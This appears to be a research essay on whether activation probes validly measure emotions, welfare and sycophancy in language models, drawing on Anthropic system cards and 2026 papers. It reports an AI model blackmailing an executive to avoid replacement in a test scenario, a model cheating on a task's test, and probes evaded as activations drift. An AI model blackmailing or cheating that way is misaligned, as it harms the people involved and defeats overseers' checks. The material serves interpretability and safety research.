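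The content of the activities could explain the correlation between probe scores and Claude's preferences. Defrauding someone is a hostile act, so a probe that detects hostility in the description will score it high, and Claude's training makes it avoid fraud. The score and the preference would then be correlated even if Claude had no emotional reaction to the activity. A classifier given only the descriptions would show how much of the correlation comes from the text.

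The steering test provides stronger evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion vector on the words describing half of the activities and left the rest unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering.

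Adding a vector determines the probe's score in advance, but not the model's choices. General disruption can't explain those choices either, because steering with two vectors at equal strength had opposite effects. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the probe had predicted preferences before steering.

The size of the effect is in doubt because the researchers chose the middle layers for this test based on analyses showing that those layers mattered for these choices. They used a later layer for most of the study. The meaning of the effect is also in doubt, because adding "hostile" to the words "format data into tables" may change what Claude takes the task to be. Claude might then avoid it as a harmful task, without any emotion about formatting data.

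Actions are better evidence than choices between hypothetical activities. In one test scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of unsteered runs. Across the blackmail tests, adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail substantially more common and adding the "calm" vector made it much rarer. The added vectors were at most a tenth as long as a typical activation. Subtracting each vector had the opposite effect.

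Subtracting "calm" at the highest strength often led Claude to email the whole company about the affair. The graders didn't count this as blackmail, so the blackmail rate alone would have understated the effect.

### Whose emotion the probe measures

The vectors follow something more local than a lasting mood in the model, though a label such as "desperate" suggests one. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's mood should differ from the tone of Claude's reply. Scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with scores at the colon before the reply (0.11), but scores at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average over the reply's first 20 tokens.

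So the score at the colon mostly predicts the tone of Claude's upcoming reply. That is useful for prediction, but anyone can read the reply a moment later. The researchers also built vectors from conversations between two generic characters and got nearly the same directions as from conversations between a user and an AI assistant, so the vectors aren't specific to Claude.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to build a probe for an emotion that a speaker has but doesn't show. They used dialogues in which an opening description gave a character one of 15 emotions, and trained a classifier to identify that emotion from activations during the character's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

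| What the character did | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hid the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Wrote a story | 76.0% |
| Discussed other people | 82.6% |

The researchers did not adopt the probe as a measure of hidden emotion, though many papers would report these figures as a success. When they ran it on ordinary documents, its scores were very low, and the top-scoring passages had little recognizable emotional content. They concluded that it may have learned quirks of the training dialogues. The story-based vectors had passed the same check, so it can distinguish a good probe from a bad one even when held-out accuracy can't.

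Despite this failure, Claude could still have a lasting emotional state. The model might store it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or retrieve it from earlier tokens only when it's relevant. But the failure leaves researchers without a validated probe for the case where they most want one.

### Emotion probes in welfare assessments

Anthropic uses the story-based probes to assess model welfare, meaning whether things can go well or badly for a model in a way that matters morally. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) combines the probes with the model's behavior and its self-reports, which are its answers to questions about its own state. Where the three agree, Anthropic counts this as "modest evidence" that they track something real about how the model processes its situation.

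Anthropic lists four reasons for trusting this model's self-reports slightly more than those of earlier models. Its answers were less formulaic, and they changed less when an interviewer rephrased questions or asked leading ones. Probe scores also correlated with the emotions in the model's answers and with its preferences between tasks.

To correlate the probes' scores with the model's answers, Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending. A language-model judge rated the emotion expressed in each answer, and the probes scored the activations. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), with depression at 0.45. Anthropic reports this range for seven dimensions, but its description of the method names only six, and calm isn't one of them.

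Squaring these correlations shows that the judge's ratings and the probe scores share between 3% and 21% of their variance. Either measure may be noisy, so the underlying agreement could be stronger. But even a perfect correlation would only show that the probe tracks the emotion a reader can see in the answer. An emotion that the answer doesn't show would make the probe and the judge disagree, but so would an error by either one.

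Anthropic therefore examined answers in which the probes detected negative emotion and the judge didn't. Many described an emotion without expressing it. In one, the model wrote of "something that functions like resistance" and added that it was "not distress exactly". The judge rated the expression of negative emotion at 1.2 out of 10, while the probe score for depression was two standard deviations above its average. The wording alone may explain the high score, since a probe for emotion concepts should respond to a discussion of distress. Anthropic also found activity related to faking and hiding emotions, but it clustered around phrases such as "performing contentment", so it too may reflect only the text.

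The evidence from preferences is weaker than the summary of the methods suggests. Across 3,600 tasks, the correlation between preference and valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22 in the four models tested, while the correlation with arousal was higher and more consistent, from 0.35 to 0.43. For Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the emotions most closely associated with preferred tasks, which is unlikely to mean that Opus likes tasks that enrage it. Anthropic suggests that the models prefer difficult problems and users in difficult circumstances, which fits a probe that responds to the content of the task. The strong correlation with "blissful" in Sonnet 4.5 came from 64 activities that included obviously harmful ones, so it may not hold for ordinary work.

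The choice of baseline can also change the sign of a result. In April, Anthropic used simple factual questions as the baseline and subtracted their scores. After that subtraction, 90 of the questions about the model's circumstances averaged 0.014 for sadness and −0.004 for joy. Messages from distressed users scored 0.043 higher for sadness and 0.028 lower for joy. If those messages were the baseline instead, the average for the 90 questions would be negative for sadness and positive for joy.

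| Baseline | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | +0.014 | −0.004 |
| Messages from distressed users | −0.043 | +0.028 |

The model's circumstances look slightly sad when factual questions are the zero point and happy when user distress is, although the activations are the same. The main chart in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 uses user distress as its baseline. Anthropic describes the emotion representations as "generally positive", but the chart shows only that they were more positive than for messages from people in distress.

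In June, Anthropic also cautioned against comparing the size of the scores across models, because the same method may produce probes that mean different things in different models. This weakens the April finding that Mythos Preview represents its circumstances less negatively than earlier models did. However, that finding compares the gap between each model's scores on two kinds of prompt, which is safer than comparing raw scores.

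In the June interviews, Mythos 5 rated its feelings about aspects of its situation on a 7-point scale, averaging 4.51. Anthropic read 57 emotion probes at the start of the turn in which the model gave its rating. The strongest correlations with the ratings were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size, such as 0.40 for "refreshed" and −0.37 for "exasperated". The interviews covered many topics, so some of the correlation may arise only because both the ratings and the probes distinguish pleasant topics from unpleasant ones.

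Anthropic also introduced some questions with a greeting that said they came from its model welfare team, and the probe scores became more positive. It notes that models also report positive feelings about this team's work. But any polite greeting might raise the scores, and telling the two explanations apart would require a greeting from another team. Either way, a question asked in a welfare interview gets a different probe score than the same question asked without an introduction.

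Mythos 5's answers repeatedly included requests that Anthropic check the model's self-reports against its internal states. Anthropic looked at the interviews where the two diverged most and found no clear sign that the model was suppressing anything, but said it would need to understand the relationship between them better to be confident. Nothing major seems to have changed since then. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for Anthropic's November models, that the welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

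### What happens when someone asks

A rating is supposed to describe the model's state before anyone asked about it, but Anthropic read the probes only after the question. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) read probes both before and after the question. They studied eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another language model playing the user.

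The researchers built probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they had a model answer neutral questions twice, once instructed to be happy and once to be sad. They subtracted the average activations in one condition from those in the other and adjusted each number in the result for its variance. They chose the layer where the probe best separated 40 new texts, each written to express one of the two moods.

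They then validated the probes without using any ratings:

- They steered each model in opposite directions along the probe and had an outside judge, a DeepSeek model, pick the reply that better expressed the state. Its choice matched the steering 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%, where guessing would give 50%.
- They had each model rewrite replies under an instruction such as to respond in the happiest way possible. They removed the instruction and scored the new replies. The scores differed in the right direction for all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly for 31.

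After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. They left the question and its answer out of the conversation that followed, so one rating couldn't influence the next.

The table shows how far the rating rose, in standard deviations, when the probe score was one standard deviation higher. Each range covers the four states' averages across the eight models.

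| Where they read the probe | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Over the reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| At the start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| At the start of the next reply, with no rating question | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| At the start of the answer to a question about the reply's length | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The model's rating was associated with the probe's reading mainly at the token just before the rating. Before the question, the association was positive and significant in only 13 of the 32 combinations, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings. After the question, this rose to 19 combinations and an average of 13.6%. Both averages overstate the association because they include only the combinations that showed an effect, and the two sets of combinations differ. Anthropic's strongest correlation in June,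 0.40, corresponds to 16% of the variance and also comes from the turn on which the model gave its rating.

Over the ten turns, the average ratings for all four states rose, but the probe scores rose only for impulsivity and fell for wellbeing, interest and focus. Someone who tracked only the ratings would have reported that the models became happier.

Martorell and Bianchi also found that the rating question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position in the conversation without the question. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by the same median amount. They conclude that asking about a state changes it, but it seems unlikely that estimating length affects a model's wellbeing as much as a question about happiness does. The probe may instead respond to a demand for a single number, or it may work differently at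 that token, since Martorell and Bianchi trained it on averages over whole replies and also scored whole replies in their test with instructed moods.

### Whether a rating is about the right state

Steering suggests that the models use these directions when they produce a rating. Steering along the matching probe changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. The control with random directions was less convincing. Martorell and Bianchi ran it on the two smallest Llama models, and only four of the eight probe directions had a larger effect than all 20 random ones.

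Even when a rating uses internal information, that information may be about a different state. After the question, the rating was most closely associated with the probe for its own state in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the eight expected by chance with four probes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The probe directions overlapped only partly, and their similarity explained little of this pattern.

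The model's ratings of itself weren't clearly about the model either. When Martorell and Bianchi asked it how the user seemed to be feeling, its answers had an association of 0.27 to 0.38 with its self-ratings. The association was only slightly stronger, at 0.31 to 0.44, when they asked about "the assistant" in the third person. For focus, the self-ratings were closer to the model's ratings of the user than to its ratings of the assistant.

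Larger models were better at distinguishing themselves from the user and one state from another. But their ratings did not follow the state before the question any more closely, and were no more specific to the matching probe. The study tested models only up to 27 billion parameters, used one wording per state and gave the models no chance to reason before answering, so it can't rule out that the much larger models in Anthropic's assessments give better ratings.

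### Has the probe earned the role of reference?

Martorell and Bianchi test the rating against the probe, which they treat as the standard. If the two disagree, a reader needs a reason to think the rating is wrong rather than the probe.

Random error in the probe isn't enough to explain the weak relationship. An explained variance of 2.0% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. With reliabilities of 0.5 for the probe and 0.8 for the ratings, Spearman's correction raises the correlation to about 0.22, or 5% of the variance. However, the analysis adjusts for each conversation's typical rating, so it mostly tests whether ratings follow changes within a conversation. Ratings that distinguished a sad conversation from a happy one, but not one turn from the next, would do badly.

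Both validation tests concern the mood that a reply expresses, because the judge read text and the instructed moods changed the text that the probe then scored. The tests support using the probe as a reference for expressed mood, though a judge alone could rate how happy a reply sounds. Neither test shows that the probe can detect a mood that the reply doesn't express. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe may measure something close to expressed emotion, but argue that a self-report is still a poor measure if it doesn't match even the mood of the model's last reply.

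That argument works if the model's state and its expressed mood normally match. If they can differ, the rating might be right and the probe wrong. An actor who has just played a cheerful scene could truthfully report being miserable, but a probe trained on cheerful and gloomy performances would score the actor as cheerful. Small language models may well have no state separate from the mood they express, but a study that compares only the rating and the probe can't establish this, because neither measure can validate the other.

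A probe read after the question is an even worse reference. The activation it reads is part of the computation that produces the rating, so it may contain the number the model is about to give. Martorell and Bianchi raise this problem themselves. A correlation at that point can show how the model arrives at its answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer describes a state that existed beforehand. The same caution applies to Anthropic's correlations from June.

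A probe would be more convincing if it predicted behavior that a reader couldn't predict from the text so far. In an example from Anthropic's April card, a model's "desperation" score climbed as the model repeatedly failed a task, then dropped once it had cheated on the task's test. If that score predicted cheating in new tasks better than a judge who had read the same transcript, the probe would have detected something the text didn't show. This would support the claim that the model has an internal state that works like desperation, but would leave open whether that state feels like anything.

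### When the developer shapes both the state and the test

Developers choose how to train a model, how to build the probes and which questions to ask. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this undermines every current measure of AI welfare. They say that current methods can't determine whether AI systems could have welfare, and that no law or release decision should depend on the results. They take no position on whether such welfare is possible.

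They argue that training can change an indicator without changing the state it is supposed to indicate. Training can make reports of distress more or less common, and fine-tuning can reshape an activation pattern. They cite an experiment in which training a model on about 600 questions and answers asserting that it was conscious also changed its preferences on 20 other matters, including shutdown and privacy. Developers can also choose indicators that suit their model. For example, a model that talks fluently about its feelings does well on a test of verbal reports but badly on one that requires bodily responses to pain.

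A stopwatch can measure a car's top speed, even though engineers decided that speed, because the stopwatch is separate from the car. But a language model's self-reports, behavior and probe scores all depend on the same trained weights, so one round of training can change all three. The emotion vectors depend on the model even more directly, because Claude wrote the stories that define them.

The models Anthropic released before Claude Opus 4.5 rated their circumstances at 3.5 to 3.6 out of 7 on average, slightly below neutral, and recent ones give ratings of about 4.4 to 4.5. The rise coincided with major changes to the way Anthropic trains Claude's character, though Anthropic doesn't claim that those changes caused it. The ratings would rise whether the new training improved the models' attitude to their situation or taught them to describe the same situation more favorably.

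The conditions of an interview can have a similar effect. Before its in-depth interviews in April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview internal documents and a draft of the welfare report, and the model then agreed with most of the report's findings. The documents give the model facts it needs for an informed opinion, but the model also learns from them what Anthropic has concluded. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects to this as "stacking the deck" in a later assessment, in which the model lowered an estimate about its own status to between 15% and 35% after reading such material. Interviewing the model with and without the draft report would show how much difference the draft makes.

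Convergent evidence can arguably validate a measure of welfare, as it does for measures of depression in people. Anthropic likewise puts more weight on cases where independent evaluations agree.

Xiao and colleagues answer that the comparison with people fails because training can change a model's reports, behavior and activations together, so agreement among them may come from the training and not from an underlying state. A person who has learned to give false answers can't also change their hormones and brain activity to match.

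This shows that agreement could be manufactured, but whether it has been in any particular model is partly an empirical question. Agreement means more if the developer discloses that no emotion probe or judge of emotion influenced the model's training or selection, and if it concerns behavior that nobody trained for. For example, steering with the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, which is hard to dismiss as a product of coaching because Anthropic's developers had no reason to teach a model that desperation should lead to blackmail.

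Agreement also needs explaining only if it is strong, and for Mythos Preview the probes and the judge correlated at no more than 0.46. If training made the model's activations and answers match, it did so poorly. But weak agreement doesn't support Anthropic's case for a common underlying state either.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that no outside event corrects a mistaken measure of welfare. When a fraud-detection system in Michigan wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, lawsuits followed and the state had to change the system. If a welfare score misses real suffering in a model, no comparable event reveals the error.

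The objection goes too far for functional emotions, because researchers can test whether a "desperation" probe predicts cheating and blackmail. It does hold for felt experience, since a model that suffers and one that only behaves as if it did could produce the same answers, actions and probe scores. Anthropic states that it doesn't take probe readings as evidence about subjective experience "in either direction".

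## A before-and-after evaluation worked through

Sycophancy, unlike felt experience, is visible in what a model writes, so anyone who can read the replies can check a claim to have reduced it. In an invented example, a team fine-tunes a model to side less often with users who are wrong. It saves 16 checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training) and scores each one's replies with a difference-of-means probe built on the original model. The team keeps the checkpoint with the lowest average score and announces that sycophancy fell by 1.8 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of scores across the original model's replies.

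Two other results get less attention. Scores from probes built from other contrasting prompts fell by only 0.3. A language-model judge that was not shown which model wrote each reply labeled 42% of 400 replies from the original model sycophantic, and 40% of 400 from the new one. We assume people have already checked this judge's labels against their own.

### What the judge's figures support

The judged rate fell by 2 percentage points. If the two sets of replies are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

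√(0.42 × 0.58/400 + 0.40 × 0.60/400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −9 to +5.

The team therefore has no good evidence that its model became less sycophantic. It also hasn't shown that nothing changed, because a fall of 9 points would also fit the data. The team would need about 4,600 replies from each model to narrow the margin of error to 2 points.

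Using the same 400 prompts for both models would reduce the margin of error. Suppose the new model stops siding with the user on 48 prompts and starts doing so on 40 others. The difference is still 2 points, but a paired analysis cuts the margin to 4.6 points, for an interval of about −7 to +3. The interval still includes zero, so the conclusion doesn't change.

If the judge instead finds sycophancy in 24% of the new model's replies and everything else stays the same, the difference is −18 points, with an interval from about −24 to −12. The judge's figures then support the claim that the new model sides with mistaken users much less often. The probe result is 1.8 in both versions of the case, so a reader can't use it to determine which version is true. Its agreement with the judge in the second version is also weak evidence that the probe is valid, because the team chose the checkpoint for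 its low probe score.

Even the successful version supports only a claim about the kind of sycophancy the judge looked for. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy at successive training stages of three open models. For the model Tülu 3, they compared the final checkpoint with the one after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example replies.

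| What the benchmark counts | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 50.9% | 45.7% | −5.2 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 84.8% | 93.5% | +8.7 |
| Validating users, avoiding direct advice or accepting their premises | 74.5% | 74.0% | −0.5 |

A team would report progress if it ran only the first benchmark and harm if it ran only the second. The hypothetical team should also count how often its new model contradicts users who are right, because a model that disagrees with everyone would score very well on replies to mistaken users.

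### How far the score could have fallen

The fall of 1.8 can't be what the team says it is. Suppose sycophantic replies have the same average probe score in both models, as do candid replies, and only their proportions change. Let d be the gap between these two averages. The overall average then falls by d times the drop in the sycophancy rate.

The gap d can't exceed about 2.03, because it contributes to the variance of the original model's scores, which is 1 by the choice of units. With 42% sycophantic replies, it contributes 0.42 × 0.58 × d², so d is at most 1/√(0.42 × 0.58).

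| Sycophancy rate after training | Largest possible fall in the average score |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04 |
| 24% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.85 |

Even if the new model never sided with a mistaken user, the change in proportions would lower the average by at most 0.85, so more than half of the reported fall must have another cause, whichever version of the case is true.

One possibility is that the model still flatters, but more mildly, which a yes-or-no judgment would miss. People could test this by rating how strong the flattery is. The other possibilities don't involve sycophancy. The new replies may differ in length or wording, and the probe may respond to that, or the fine-tuning may have moved the activations of every reply, including candid ones.

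The fall of 0.3 on the other probes is compatible with a real drop to 24% only if those probes separate the two kinds of reply very well. If the rate is 40%, the fall is far too large to come from a change in proportions alone. Part of it may come from the same shift in activations that produced the fall of 1.8. If scores vary about equally along two directions and the activations move only along the first, a cosine of 0.17 between the directions is enough to turn a fall of 1.8 along the first into a fall of 0.3 along the second.

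### Picking the lowest of many scores

Part of the fall comes from how the team chose its checkpoint. Every average score contains some error, and the checkpoint with the lowest of 16 scores probably had a negative error by chance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a standard result for the size of this effect. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of four will look better than it is by an average of 1.03 standard deviations of the error, and the best of 16 by 1.77.

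When the candidates' true values differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true values for the 16 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, in the units of the reported score. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the lowest will be about 1.77 × 0.5 = 0.89 below the average checkpoint. The real share of this lead is 0.3²/0.5², or 36%, so 0.32 is real and 0.57 is luck. The luck is probably smaller than this because checkpoints from a single training run resemble one another, so the team had fewer than 16 independent chances.

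Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items not used for selection removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

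The invented team needs a different measure as well as new prompts. New prompts would remove the luck that came from the original ones. But if the old direction scores one checkpoint too low because of how that checkpoint's activations moved, it will still do so on new prompts.

Selecting a checkpoint by its judged rate also biases the result. For a checkpoint with a true rate of 40%, the judged rate over 400 replies has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the team had picked the lowest judged rate among 16 such checkpoints, it could have expected an apparent improvement of about 4 points from chance alone, and it would have had to judge a new set of replies before reporting a figure.

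*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training on a probe score can lower the score without removing the behavior. A score used as a training target therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure that wasn't used in training.

### The old direction and a refitted one

The team used the original model's direction for both measurements. This kept the direction the same, but fine-tuning changes the activations it is applied to. The two-number example from earlier in the report shows how this can cause problems. In the original model, sycophantic replies average (4, 6) and candid ones (1, 2), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that after fine-tuning, sycophantic replies average (5, 2) and candid ones (1, −1). A direction refitted on the new model would be (0.8, 0.6), which is only 16 degrees from the old one.

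| Replies | Original model, old direction | New model, old direction | New model, refitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 7.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Candid | 2.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Half of each | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

A model that flatters in half of its replies now scores 2.2 on the old direction, the same as wholly candid replies scored before. The old direction still separates flattering from candid replies by 4.8, compared with 5.0 before. The AUROC would barely change because it depends only on the order of the scores, but a before-and-after comparison also depends on their level.

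This happens in practice, as Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with an updated version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts above the threshold at least doubled or halved. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. If the scores followed a bell curve and only their average moved, that rise would correspond to a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations. The real shift is less simple because the spread changed too. Still, a published update can move scores on the same prompts by an amount not far short of the invented team's 1.8.

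Fine-tuning can also damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of safety probe on two models after a range of updates. After LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, about 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the information was still present but could no longer be detected well along the old direction. In Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, observed activations drifting until a deception probe no longer detected deception, whether or not training penalized the probe's score.

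Other probes still work after larger changes to the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes for harmful requests to eight successors of the models they were trained on. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and the angle didn't predict the change. This is good evidence against discarding a probe just because its direction has rotated, but it doesn't make it safe to compare the level of a probe's scores between the original model and its successor. On harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, the probes flagged 29% to 42% in the original models and 38% to 68% in the four successors trained on another model's reasoning.

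Refitting the probe on the new model restores the ranking but gives the scores a different zero point and unit. In the table, the refitted direction gives 2.7 for the half-and-half model, and subtracting that from the original 4.7 would be like subtracting a Celsius reading from a Fahrenheit one. A high AUROC for the refitted probe doesn't support the team's claim either. It means that the new model's activations still differ between sycophantic and candid replies, which can be true however rarely the model is sycophantic.

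A third option is to keep the old probe and learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using texts that both models have read. In one set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 stale probes this way, without labels. However, Shire and Kim found that such maps can preserve AUROC and still leave the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags far from its target. The map also complicates before-and-after claims because it is built to make the new model's activations match the old ones on the same texts, so it tends to erase any difference between the models on those texts, including a real one.

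### Letting fresh labels decide

The easiest check needs no labels. The team runs the new model over the replies the original model wrote and scores them with the old direction. The text is the same, so a change in the score can't come from a change in what the model writes. If the average score falls by 1.6 on these old replies, the new model's own writing can account for only 0.2 of the reported 1.8 drop.

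To find out whether the probe still works, the team needs independent labels for the new model's replies. People who can't see the probe scores label, say, 200 replies to prompts that weren't used to build the probe or choose the checkpoint. The team then calculates the AUROC on these replies for the old direction and for one refitted on other labeled replies.

Suppose the old direction gets 0.58 and the refitted one 0.86. If 80 of the 200 replies are sycophantic, the first figure has a margin of about 0.08 and is hardly distinguishable from chance. The old direction no longer works on the new model, so the fall of 1.8 in its score is not evidence about sycophancy. If both directions get about 0.86, the old one still ranks the new model's replies correctly, but its level may have shifted. The team can check by comparing sycophantic replies before and after, and candid replies before and after.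 If both groups score about 1.7 lower, nearly all of the fall is a shift in the scale. If neither direction beats chance, the team has no working linear probe for the new model.

With the labels, a team can also put the two models on a common scale by expressing each average as a position between that model's candid and sycophantic replies. In the two-number example, the half-and-half model is at 0.5 in all three columns. But a team that has labeled enough randomly chosen replies to do this can answer the original question without a probe, by counting the sycophantic ones.

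In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognizes a test, without mentioning this recognition in its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign provides such a label for each reply. The researchers then applied ten linear probes, built on the original model without using the sign, to activations from before the sign appeared. None of the probes recovered the label reliably. The labels don't show whether fine-tuning made the probes inaccurate or the probes had never tracked recognition of a test. The sign is also imperfect. In one set of agent scenarios, it appeared in only 0.4% of replies even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. But without it, the researchers would have had no way to find out that the probes' scores were unreliable.

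### The four possible outcomes

A before-and-after study can have four outcomes, depending on whether the probe score and the independently measured behavior changed. "No clear change" means the interval for that change includes zero.

| Probe score | Behavior | What the result supports | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | Fell | The model shows less of the behavior, as measured. The size of the probe's fall adds little. | Try other measures of the behavior, and test the probe on labeled replies from the new model. |
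| Fell | No clear change | Activations moved along this direction. Nothing yet suggests that the behavior changed. | Score the same stored replies with both models, then compare the old and refitted directions on fresh labels. |
| No clear change | Fell | The model shows less of the behavior, and the probe missed it. | Find out what the probe responds to, and whether the judge reacted to a change in style. |
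| No clear change | No clear change | There is no evidence of an effect, which is weaker than evidence of no effect. | Look at the width of both intervals, and check that both measures detect a model instructed to show the behavior. |

The first version of the invented case belongs in the second row and the 24% version in the first. The third row can occur when the probe detects whether the user has made a doubtful claim. Such a probe will give the prompts the same scores as before, even if the model has learned to correct the user, so it would measure sycophancy poorly while still detecting doubtful claims well. A shift in the scale could also have hidden a real fall in the score, so the stored-reply check is worth running here too.

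In the second row, the team might argue that it changed an internal tendency that the replies don't yet show. That is possible, but it isn't the claim the team announced. Testing it would require a prediction that could fail, such as that the new model will stick to its answers longer than the old one when users keep objecting.

### What a report should disclose

Published standards cover much of what a reader needs. A validity framework for interpretability research applies its criteria to probing in *Case Study*. The criteria include whether a probe's results are reliable, hold on other data, beat a suitable baseline and have a known scale, and whether the conclusion goes further than the evidence. These are sound criteria for a probe score. Under the framework, a measurement without an intervention also lacks internal validity. That standard is right for a claim that the model uses a representation,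 but too strict for a claim that a score tracks behavior, because a score can do that even if the model doesn't use the representation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that researchers should report how stable their findings are across random seeds and data splits, and show the trend across layers as well as the peak. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) proposes a "Validity Card" for scores computed from text embeddings. At a minimum, the card documents the score's stability and whether it measures something distinct from nuisance factors, but it includes comparison with an outside criterion only where feasible. A claim that training changed a model's behavior requires that comparison, because the behavior is the criterion.

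A report on a before-and-after probe result should therefore disclose:

- the claim in one sentence, and whether it concerns activations, behavior or a cause of behavior;
- what counted as the behavior, who or what judged it, whether the judge was blind to the model, and how well it agreed with people;
- the counts before and after, with an interval for the difference;
- the contrasting prompts, tokens, layer and units behind the score, and the result for every alternative set of prompts, not just the average;
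- every use of the score in training or selection, including the number of checkpoints compared;
- whether the second measurement used the old direction or a refitted one, how each performed on fresh labels from the new model, and how far the score moved on identical text;
- the results for content-free directions and for a classifier that reads only the text;
- the nuisances the researchers considered and the test for each, which *Decodability Is Not Validity* treats as necessary evidence but not as proof that the score is valid.
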